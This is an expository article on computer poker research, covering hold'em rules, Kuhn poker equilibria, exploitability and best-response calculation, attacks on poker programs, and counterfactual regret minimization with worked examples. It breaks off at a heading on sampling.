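# Computer poker strength from limit hold'em solvers to Libratus and Pluribus

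## Hold'em poker as a game of hidden information

Since the early 2000s, most research on poker-playing programs has focused on Texas hold'em. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues wrote that any competent human could easily beat the best programs from before 2003. Their own programs did much better. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved one two-player version of hold'em, and by 2019 programs had beaten leading professionals at both two-player and six-player hold'em.

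Poker interested mathematicians long before anyone could program a computer to play it. Émile Borel and John von Neumann wanted a mathematical rationale for bluffing, and their work helped found game theory (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see, whereas in chess or checkers both players see the whole position.

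### The rules

In poker, a hand is a single deal, from the shuffle to the payout. It starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds follows. The dealer next turns up three shared cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step.

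On each turn, a player can fold, giving up the hand and any chips already bet; call, matching the opponent's bet; or raise, matching it and adding more. If everyone else folds, the last player left wins the pot without showing any cards, so a weak hand can win. Otherwise the remaining players reveal their cards after the river, and the pot goes to whoever can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones.

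In limit hold'em, a bet or raise is fixed at one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two, with at most four bets in a round. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of chips, from a minimum up to everything they have. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) sets out in full the no-limit version that most researchers use, in which both players' stacks are reset to 200 big blinds before every hand.

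The two-player game is called heads-up. The dealer posts the small blind and acts first before the flop and last in every later round. The two players alternate as dealer from hand to hand. At a six-player table, the two players to the dealer's left post the blinds, and the deal moves around the table. The cards and betting otherwise work the same way.

Poker stakes vary widely, so researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g (the "g" stands for "game", meaning one hand). A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 in the big blind and 500 in the small blind, or 750 mbb/g on average. Moravčík and colleagues give a rule of thumb that professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g, which is ten cents a hand when the big blind is $2.

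A ten-cent edge is small compared with the luck of the cards. Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of one hand of heads-up limit at about five big blinds, a hundred times the professional's edge of 50 mbb/g. With that much variation, it takes roughly 40,000 hands for such an edge to be two standard errors above zero. Pots can grow far larger in no-limit.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

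A game state is everything that has happened in a hand so far, including the face-down cards, so no player sees all of it. An information set, or decision point, is the set of all states that look the same to the player who has to act. Before the flop, for example, a player sees two cards, and the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs from the other fifty, so 1,225 states belong to a single information set. A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at every information set. It cannot give different probabilities for different states within a set, because the player cannot tell them apart.

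Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, called the value of the game. As Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen point out in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, the equilibria are also interchangeable, so one player's strategy from any equilibrium forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other. A program therefore needs to find only one equilibrium, and by playing its strategy from that equilibrium, it gets at least the value of the game on average against any opponent.

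In two-player hold'em, one seat is better than the other, but the players alternate seats, so the game's value over a pair of hands, one from each seat, is zero. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy therefore at worst breaks even in the long run.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as

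exploitability of *s* = *v* − *u*(*s*, best response to *s*)

where *v* is the value of the game and *u* is what *s* earns, on average, against its best response. With the seats alternating, it is simply the best response's average winnings over the two seats. An equilibrium strategy scores zero and a player who always folds scores 750 mbb/g. (Working the number out for a serious program means finding the best response across the whole game, which is a large computation.) The measure suits poker better than chess. A strong chess program with one fatal line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, observe, since both lose the game. Poker players lose in chips, so a small flaw can show up as a small number.

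With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player any particular result, because the others can change their strategies in ways that hurt that player. In some equilibria of a three-player version of the toy game described below, the second player can shift winnings between the other two without losing anything.

### Kuhn poker, and why good players bluff

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) reduces poker to a game that a person can solve by hand. The deck has three cards, which later writers usually call a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and draws a card. The first player passes or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player also passes or bets one chip, and if the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. The higher card wins one chip if both players passed and two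 if one called the other's bet. A player who folds loses the ante. The game has twelve information sets.

A player should never fold a king or call with a jack. The queen is harder to play because it beats a jack but loses to a king. Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets. If the second player always folds here, the first player can bet every jack and steal the ante whenever the other card is the queen. If the second player always calls, the first player can stop bluffing, bet the kings, and win an extra chip from each queen. Under Kuhn's payoffs, a second player who otherwise plays perfectly loses 1/6 of an ante per hand by always folding the queen, and 1/9 by always calling with it.

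The solution is to call just often enough that a bluff gains nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the second player calls with the queen. A first player who holds the jack and passes will lose exactly one chip. One who bets it runs into the king half the time and loses two chips; the other half of the time the queen calls, with probability *q*, and the bluffer loses two, or folds, and the bluffer wins one. So the bluff earns, on average,

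½ × (−2) + ½ × [−2*q* + (1 − *q*)] = −½ − 3*q*/2

This equals −1, the result of passing, when *q* is 1/3. In equilibrium the second player calls a bet with the queen one time in three.

The second player also has to bluff. In equilibrium, the second player responds to a pass by betting every king and one jack in three. If the first player holds the queen, one bet in four is therefore a bluff. Calling costs one chip for a chance at the three already in the pot, so calling and folding have the same expected value. Kuhn showed that the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has infinitely many. The first player can bet the king with any probability, provided they bet the jack a third as often and, after passing with the queen, call a bet with a probability equal to the jack's betting rate plus 1/3. With any of these strategies, the game is worth −1/18 of an ante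 per hand to the first player, a disadvantage Kuhn attributed to having to act first.

The bluffs follow from the payoffs, not from psychology, and they change when the payoffs change. If the bet is half the size of the ante, the second player should bluff with a jack only one time in five. If the bet is more than twice the ante, neither player bluffs. A no-limit player chooses the size of each bet, so a program has to find a suitable mix of strong hands and bluffs for every size it uses, and a suitable reply to every size it faces.

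Equilibrium play is also defensive. Against a second player who calls with the queen one time in three, a first player who bluffs with every jack does exactly as well as one who never bluffs, so the equilibrium strategy does not exploit the mistake of always bluffing. A program that studied its opponent and adapted could win more, but departing from equilibrium would expose it to a counter-strategy.

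### Why chess-style search fails

A chess program searches for its next move rather than working out a strategy for the whole game. It builds part of the tree of moves from the current position, estimates how good the positions at the far edge are, and works backward to the best move, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, described this method as the core of most game-playing programs and explained why it does not carry over to poker. A poker program has no single position to search from because it cannot determine which state the game is in. Predictable play also gives away information in poker, whereas the best move in chess remains best even if the opponent expects it.

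The value of a poker position, unlike that of a chess position, depends on the strategies the players used to reach it. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds the queen, passes, and then faces a bet. If the second player never bluffs, calling loses two chips and folding loses one. If the second player bets every jack, calling breaks even on average. The queen, the chips and the sequence of bets are the same in both cases, but the value of calling changes with how the second player would have played each card they might hold, including the one they turn out not to have. How often the second player should bluff depends, in turn, on how often the first player would call. Moravčík and colleagues call this recursive reasoning, and it is why a program cannot safely judge a poker situation in isolation.

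Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, give an even simpler example, rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three choices earn zero on average. A chess-style search that looks one move ahead and uses those equilibrium values therefore scores every choice as zero, and it cannot recover the 40/40/20 mix from those scores. If the program broke the tie by always playing rock, it would lose every time to an opponent who noticed.

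Brown and colleagues also describe what a poker position would have to contain to be searchable. In their example, each player gets one card from a deck of 52, but only a referee sees the cards. On each turn the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player really has. Everyone can update the odds on every card after each action, and no player knows anything that the others do not. This game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, provided the players know each other's strategies. A position now includes 104 probabilities, one per card for each player, and a single move consists of 156, one for each action with each card. In hold'em each player has up to 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Poker can be searched using positions of this kind, but for years nobody knew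 how to do it soundly in a game as large as hold'em, and the leading programs computed a complete strategy before play began.

### How large the games are

Computing a complete strategy takes more work as the number of information sets grows. In heads-up limit, they can be counted by multiplication because the betting options in one round do not depend on the bets in earlier rounds. By the river, a player may have seen any of about 56 billion combinations of private and shared cards, and 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision there. The product of these two numbers makes up nearly all of the total. No-limit is harder to count because a player's betting options depend on their remaining chips. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, published the first exact figures for the versions that programs played in competition.

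| Heads-up game | Game states | Information sets | Information sets after merging equivalent suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |
| No-limit, blinds of $1 and $2, $400 each | 1.38 × 10⁵¹ | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.00 × 10⁴⁶ |
| No-limit, blinds of $50 and $100, $20,000 each | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰ |

In the last column, hands that differ only in the naming of the suits count as one hand, which loses no information relevant to play. The commonly cited figure of about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points for heads-up no-limit comes from the bottom row, and is not far below the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ that Moravčík and colleagues quote for go.

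A game's size is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Heads-up limit has fewer states than checkers, but researchers solved checkers in 2007, eight years before heads-up limit. The two no-limit rows describe nearly the same game, and each player has 200 big blinds in both. The second is more than 10¹¹³ times as large only because finer betting increments allow more bet sizes. Johanson notes that a player with $20,000 probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

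## Computing exploitability

A player who alternates seats needs two strategies, *s*₁ for the first seat and *s*₂ for the second, and an opponent can attack both. Written out for the two seats, the formula for exploitability becomes:

exploitability of *s* = ½ × [*u*₂(*s*₁, best response to *s*₁) + *u*₁(best response to *s*₂, *s*₂)]

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the average winnings of whoever sits in the first and second seat. The value of the game cancels out because one seat's expected gain is the other's expected loss. This is useful in hold'em because nobody knew the game's value when researchers first did this calculation.

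### A best response in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the second player mistakenly calls every bet with the queen instead of one in three, but otherwise follows the equilibrium, betting every king and one jack in three after a pass. The first player's best response is as follows, with winnings in antes.

| First player's card | Best response | Against a jack | Against a queen | Against a king | Average |
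|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Pass, fold to a bet | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Pass, fold to a bet | +1/3 | – | −1 | −1/3 |
| King | Bet | +1 | +2 | – | +3/2 |

Bluffing with the jack would now lose two chips every time, so the first player stops bluffing. Betting with the queen would win one chip against a jack and lose two against a king, which is slightly worse than passing. The first player should always bet with the king, since the second player always calls with the queen.

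Each card comes up a third of the time, so the first player wins (−1 − 1/3 + 3/2) / 3 = 1/18 of an ante per hand. Against a second player who makes no mistakes, the first player loses 1/18. The difference, 1/9 of an ante per hand, is the cost of always calling given earlier. It comes entirely from the king, which earns 3/2 against a player who always calls and 7/6 against the equilibrium. If the player who always calls alternates seats and plays the first one perfectly, the mistake can only happen on every other hand, so the formula above gives an exploitability of 1/18.

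The queen also shows how the calculation handles hidden cards. Suppose the first player passes with it and then faces a bet. The best response has to be the same whether the other card is a jack or a king, so it must weigh the two possibilities. The second player bets one jack in three and every king, so the weights are 1/3 and 1. Calling wins two chips with weight 1/3 and loses two with weight 1, for a total of −4/3. Folding loses one chip either way, which also totals −4/3, so the table could equally list "call".

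These weights, called reach probabilities, measure how likely the opponent's strategy is to reach a given point with each card. A computer does the same sum at every point where a hand can end, then works back toward the deal. The computer keeps the action with the highest value wherever the best responder acts, and adds up the values of the branches wherever the opponent or the deck decides.

### Making the calculation fit limit hold'em

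The obvious method visits every game state once. Johanson and colleagues put the number of states in heads-up limit at 9.17 × 10¹⁷, and visiting them all at three billion a second would take about ten years. Johanson's later count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷ would still mean more than three years. Researchers had been writing programs that aimed at an equilibrium since 2003, but they had no way to check how close the programs came. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, recalls that newer programs beat older ones, but that it was unclear whether exploitability was falling.

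In 2011 Johanson and colleagues made the calculation practical with four changes, none of which affects the answer.

The most important change was to walk through a tree of public states. A public state is what an onlooker would know from seeing the betting and the shared cards but no private cards. The older method looked up the opponent's strategy again for each hand the best responder could hold. But the opponent cannot see the best responder's cards, so the opponent's reach probabilities are the same for all of those hands. The new method therefore visits each public state once. It passes forward one list of the opponent's reach probabilities and returns a list of values, one for each pair of cards the best responder could hold. There are up to 1,326 such pairs, so this can avoid up to 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups. Johanson and colleagues estimated a speedup of about 110 times in practice.

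The next change speeds up the showdown. Once five shared cards are on the table, 47 cards remain, and each player could hold any of 1,081 pairs. Comparing every pair with every other takes more than a million steps. The faster method sorts the pairs by strength and runs through them from weakest to strongest, tracking how much of the opponent's probability lies below, level with and above the current pair. Because two players cannot hold the same card, the method subtracts the opponent's pairs that contain either of the best responder's cards. This subtracts the pair made of both cards twice, so the method adds it back once. The pairs need sorting only once for each set of shared cards, however the betting went. The change made evaluation 7.7 times faster.

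If the program under test plays hands the same way whenever they differ only in the naming of the suits, the computer can also reduce its work by evaluating one of them and multiplying the result by the number of equivalent hands. In hold'em, this makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.

Finally, Johanson and colleagues split the work into independent pieces. Seven betting sequences in the first round lead to a flop, and there are 1,755 different flops after merging equivalent suits, which makes 12,285 pieces for each seat and 24,570 in all. Each piece took about four and a half minutes, so one processor would have needed 76 days. With 72 processors, the job took just over a day.

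### The 2010 competition programs

Johanson and colleagues then asked the programmers of several entries in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition to let them measure the programs' exploitability. The table shows the results in mbb/g, along with how the programs did against Rockhopper, which won the competition's runoff event, and PULPO, which won its bankroll event. The PULPO column comes from Johanson's thesis.

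| Program | Against Rockhopper | Against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | −3 ± 2 | +2 ± 4 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | −1 ± 4 | +9 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | +1 ± 5 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | +7 ± 5 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | – | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 | 422 |

A player who always folds has an exploitability of 750 mbb/g, one who always calls 1,163 and one who always raises 3,698. All seven programs were much less exploitable than these. The two columns of match results are a poor guide to exploitability. Both Hyperboreans, GGValuta and PULPO finished within 9 mbb/g of Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399. Rockhopper won its event even though a perfect opponent would have won more than twice as much from it as from either Hyperborean.

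PULPO is the clearest case. Its programmer did not set out to approximate an equilibrium. It used a pure strategy, which always takes the same action at a given information set. This made it easier to exploit in principle but better at beating weak opponents. The bankroll event rewarded total winnings against the other entrants, so this helped PULPO. Littlerock, the weakest program in the table, lost 125 mbb/g to PULPO but only 70 to the less exploitable of the two Hyperboreans. None of the entrants was in a position to find and exploit PULPO's flaws.

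An exploitability of 135 mbb/g is more than two and a half times the 50 mbb/g that professionals aim for. But the best response is computed with complete knowledge of the program's strategy, including how often it bluffs in every situation, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent without that knowledge could win as much. Johanson also notes that even Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, was "shockingly exploitable by human standards," so the professionals evidently did not find most of its weaknesses.

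Exploitability and competition results sometimes agree. Johanson also computed the exploitability of four programs from the 2012 competition. Slumbot, written by Eric Jackson, was the least exploitable at 91 mbb/g, and it won both the runoff and the bankroll event.

### Bounds for no-limit

No comparable calculation is possible for full no-limit hold'em. The savings above come mostly from the cards, but they don't help enough because most of the game's size comes from the betting. Computing a best response would require considering every bet size at every turn and every sequence of bets that could follow. The game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to visit even once each.

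Researchers can attack a program and measure how much they win. Since no attack wins more than the best response, any legal strategy that wins 500 mbb/g on average proves that the program's exploitability is at least 500 mbb/g. This method gives no upper bound, because a better attack might win more.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an attack of this kind, called local best response, that takes little computation. The attacker must know how likely the program is to take each action with every pair of cards it might hold. At the start of a hand, all the pairs the program could have are equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives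 the exact probability of each pair the program could hold. Poker players call this distribution the program's range.

When it is the attacker's turn, it assumes that after its next action neither player will bet again. It then picks whichever action has the highest expected value on that assumption. Suppose there is no bet to match, the pot is *P*, and the attacker is considering a bet of *b*. The program's range shows how often it would fold, *f*. It also shows how often the attacker would win at the showdown if the program called, *w*. The bet is worth

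*f* × *P* + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*) × *b*]

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds on the river and the attacker's cards beat 40% of the program's range. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the attacker would beat only 20% of the hands that call, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds. The attacker therefore bets, and the bluff is profitable because the program folds too much.

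Lisý and Bowling tried this on four programs built by solving a smaller version of the game (an abstraction): two Hyperboreans from earlier competitions, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They played 100,000 hands for each setting, with both sides taking each seat. The attacker's average winnings, in mbb/g, were:

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
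|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,000 mbb/g under at least one setting, four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. By comparison, fewer than 24 mbb/g separated the top three programs of 2016 in their matches with each other. Most of the losses could be inflicted with pot-sized and all-in bets, which were almost always among the sizes the programs had prepared for. Lisý and Bowling therefore attributed most of the losses to the way the programs grouped similar hands together.

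In the table, an attacker with 56 bet sizes in every round usually wins far less than one with the same sizes in only two rounds, even though it can do everything the other can. This happens because local best response is greedy. It bets as soon as betting looks profitable, when it could often win more by letting the pot grow and waiting for more information.

The effect is easy to see against a player who always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait for the river and go all in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It does this on half of all hands and wins three times out of four, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response, if allowed to go all in from the start, does so too early and averages 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the river, it averaged the full 50.

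### Why a failed attack proves little

A large win for local best response is solid evidence of a flaw in its opponent, but a loss is much harder to interpret because local best response has weaknesses of its own. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguishes every possible hand but considers only four actions (fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in), using stacks of 100 big blinds. Limited to the same four actions, local best response lost 536 mbb/g, even though a true best response, which could be computed for this restricted game, won 90 mbb/g. When Lisý and Bowling allowed other bet sizes, which the program had to round to the nearest size it had, local best response won 2,403 mbb/g.

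This matters for DeepStack, a program from 2016 that works out its strategy during play. Local best response lost more than 350 mbb/g to it under every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that this does not prove DeepStack flawless, but conclude that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that beat the older programs. That seems right, and the result is still progress, because the same attack had won several big blinds a hand from each of those programs. But nobody can estimate DeepStack's exploitability from local best response's loss.

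Comparing two bounds is risky for the same reason. Local best response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot at their worst settings. Act1 may be closer to equilibrium, or its flaws may be harder for this attack to exploit.

### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb made for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with an attacker that learns. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary learning problem, because the opponent can be treated as part of the environment. Their attacker combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. During the search, it draws the opponent's hidden cards from the exact odds given the play so far. It never looks at the real ones, because a best response must also be computed without that information.

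Researchers tested the method in games where the true answer was available. In Leduc poker, a tiny game often used for testing, the learned attacker with a neural network found between 86% and 93% of what a perfect attacker would win. In heads-up hold'em, it found 99% against a player who acts at random, while local best response found only 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and local best response found 99%, as expected, because local best response assumes its opponent will always call.

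The Leduc tests also show how little a match can reveal about exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained a program with a standard learning method and played it against a near-perfect equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy won only 30% as much as a best response would have. The trained program was slightly more exploitable than random play.

Learning a best response takes a lot of computation, however. An exact best response in Leduc takes about 30 microseconds to compute, and the learned one took 150 seconds. In chess and Go, each attack used 68 of Google's specialised chips for a day. The learner can also fail to make progress. In chess, it beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not the versions with more training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it beat a strong version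 by steering the game toward final positions that the program misjudged. Human players would have removed the dead stones and scored those games as wins for the program, so the flaw lay partly in computer Go's scoring rules.

Recent studies still use both kinds of attack but add safeguards. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers against each strategy and reports the most successful one, which gives the tightest bound for that amount of effort. It also tests for failed searches. An attacker can always copy the strategy it is attacking, so the search has failed if the attacker earns less than the strategy earns against itself. This test catches only the worst failures, because an attacker can pass it and still miss most of the possible winnings.

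*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tracks a program called Solly as it learns Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Trained attackers won about one unit per round from an early version and about a quarter of a unit from later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn two units per round. The decline suggests that Solly was improving, though it could also mean that its remaining flaws had become harder for attackers to learn. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies local best response to competitive Pokémon. One version of its program performed competitively against a fixed set of opponents, but local best response exploited it regardless of how it chose its moves, much as a best response would have exploited PULPO.

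Exact calculation has also spread to more games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released code that computes exact exploitability for five games, including a version of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, and the calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues wanted an alternative to the two usual tests of a learning method. Exploitability in tiny games like Leduc rewards near-perfect precision at a handful of recurring decisions, and head-to-head results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Using exact figures from some 7,000 training runs, they found that several methods designed specifically for hidden information did no better than simpler, general-purpose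 ones.

No-limit hold'em is still far beyond such methods. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, trained a no-limit program on a single graphics card that plays about as well as the latest Slumbot. They measured exploitability in much simpler games, but for hold'em they compared their program with Slumbot instead.

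## Counterfactual regret minimization

A best response shows how much a strategy loses. To find a better strategy, most poker researchers since 2007 have used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The algorithm plays a game against itself many times and adjusts its strategy separately at each information set. It replaced linear programming, which ran out of memory on games much smaller than hold'em.

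### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the variable values that maximize a weighted sum, subject to constraints on other weighted sums. The earliest way to apply it to poker was to list every strategy that makes a fixed choice at each information set and tabulate the average result for every pair of strategies. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such strategies and the table is small. But the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets, and Bowling and colleagues put it at more than 10⁸⁶ for Leduc poker, which has only 288 information sets.

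I. V. Romanovskii, and later Daphne Koller and colleagues, found a much smaller formulation called the sequence form. It has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions. For the first player in Kuhn poker holding the queen, the variables are the probabilities of betting, of passing, of passing and then calling, and of passing and then folding. The first two must add up to 1, and the last two to the probability of passing. Each way the hand can end then involves just one variable from each player, so with one player's variables fixed, the average result is a weighted sum of the other's. If the variables were instead ordinary probabilities at each decision, calculating the average result would require multiplying the probabilities of a player's successive choices, and the problem would no longer be linear.

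Billings and colleagues used the sequence form to build their 2003 programs. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a game invented for research, which has 3.94 million information sets after merging equivalent suits. Solving much larger games was difficult because, as Bowling and colleagues explain, efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3.5 million times as many information sets as Rhode Island hold'em, so it would have needed roughly 12 trillion times the memory.

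### Regret matching

After a number of rounds, a player's regret for an action is the total they would have won by choosing it every time, if the opponent's play in each round had been unchanged, minus the total they actually won.

Suppose a player would have won 3 chips more by always choosing action A, 1 chip more by always choosing B, and 2 chips fewer by always choosing C. The regrets are 3, 1 and −2. Under regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, the player chooses only among actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. The player therefore chooses A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each with equal probability.

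A player who follows this rule has an average regret of at most Δ√*A*/√*T* after *T* rounds, no matter how the opponent plays. Here *A* is the number of actions and Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible results. The player may do badly at first, but in the long run does at least as well as if they had always played the best single action.

### Counterfactual value

A poker player can't keep a separate regret for every possible strategy, because there are far too many. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that it is enough to run regret matching separately at each information set, provided it uses the right measure of an action's worth. Later papers call this measure counterfactual value. For an action *a* at an information set *I*, it is

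*v*(*I*, *a*) = sum over the states *h* in *I* of [probability that the cards and the opponent lead to *h*] × [average winnings from *h* after taking *a*]

The probability leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had tried to reach *I*. If it included them, an information set that the player currently avoids would have no weight, and the player's strategy there would never improve.

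One iteration of CFR has four steps:

1. Use regret matching to turn the regrets at each information set into a current strategy. Before the first iteration all regrets are zero, so every action is equally likely.
2. Go through the game tree, working out how likely each player's strategy is to reach each state and how much each player wins on average from there.
3. At each information set, find the counterfactual value of every action and of the current mix of actions. Add the difference between the two to that action's regret.
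4. Add the current strategy to a running total, weighted by the probability that the player's own choices lead to that information set.

At the end, the running totals are rescaled into probabilities. This average strategy is the algorithm's answer.

### One iteration in Kuhn poker

When the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet, the first player may hold either the jack or the king. Each of these two deals is one of six equally likely deals. Both players start by acting at random, so the first player bets half the time with either card. Each of the two states therefore has a weight of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

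Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a value of −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The current strategy chooses each action half the time, so its value is −1/12. The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12. Only calling has positive regret, so the second player always calls in the next iteration.

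The first player adjusts at the same time. The table shows both players over four iterations, with all updates made at the end of each.

| Iteration | First player bets the jack | First player bets the king | Second player calls with the queen | Average calling rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 7/8 |

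At first the second player folds so often that the first player gains by betting every hand. Once the second player always calls with the queen, bluffing loses money, and the first player has stopped by the fourth iteration. Folding the queen is now the better reply, but its regret is well below zero after the early iterations and must rise above zero before the second player folds at all. When the calling rate eventually drops below one in three, bluffing becomes profitable again and the first player's regret for not bluffing starts to rise.

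The latest strategy can therefore keep swinging from one side of the equilibrium to the other, since the current regrets don't keep the second player's calling rate at its equilibrium value of 1/3. Averaging the strategies evens out the swings. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker, so the average calling rate must approach 1/3, though it is still far from it after four iterations.

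The weights in step 4 make no difference here because the second player has no earlier choices. They matter for the first player, who decides whether to call with the queen only after passing. In the first three iterations, the first player passes the queen with probability 1/2, 0 and 1/4, and would call a bet with probability 1/2, 1 and 1. The second iteration has no weight because the first player never passed the queen. The average calling rate is (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, whereas a plain average would give 5/6. This weighting is equivalent to averaging the sequence-form probabilities.

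### Why low regret means low exploitability

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Reducing each one therefore reduces the total. Combined with the guarantee for regret matching, this gives

average regret after *T* iterations ≤ Δ × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

where *N* is the number of information sets at which the player acts and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, *N* is 6 and *A* is 2, so the bound is about 34/√*T*. It takes 11.5 million iterations to guarantee an average regret below a hundredth of an ante.

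In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players means that their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose the first player won *u* per hand on average, so the second player won −*u*, and neither has an average regret above ε. Then no fixed strategy could win more than *u* + ε against the second player's average strategy, or more than −*u* + ε against the first player's. Because *u* cancels, these two maximum winnings add up to at most 2ε. Exploitability is half their sum when the players alternate seats, so it is at most ε. With more than two players, the winnings don't cancel and the proof fails, although CFR has still produced strong programs.

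CFR improves most on linear programming in its memory use. It stores two numbers for each action at each information set, one for regret and one for the average strategy, for a total of 48 numbers in Kuhn poker. Doubling the number of information sets doubles the memory CFR needs but quadruples the memory linear programming needs.

Zinkevich and colleagues tried CFR on simplified versions of heads-up limit hold'em that grouped similar hands together. The largest had 1.65 × 10¹² game states and 57 million information sets, while the best earlier methods had handled about 10¹⁰ states. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g. That figure is for an opponent limited to the same simplified game, and exploitability in real hold'em could be much higher.

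The general bound is useless at this scale. Even ignoring the shortcut described next, it guarantees only that average regret is below about 50,000 big blinds per hand, in a game where a player can lose at most 24. Zinkevich and colleagues derived a tighter bound for poker that doesn't depend on how finely hands are grouped. In their experiments, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets.

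### Sampling

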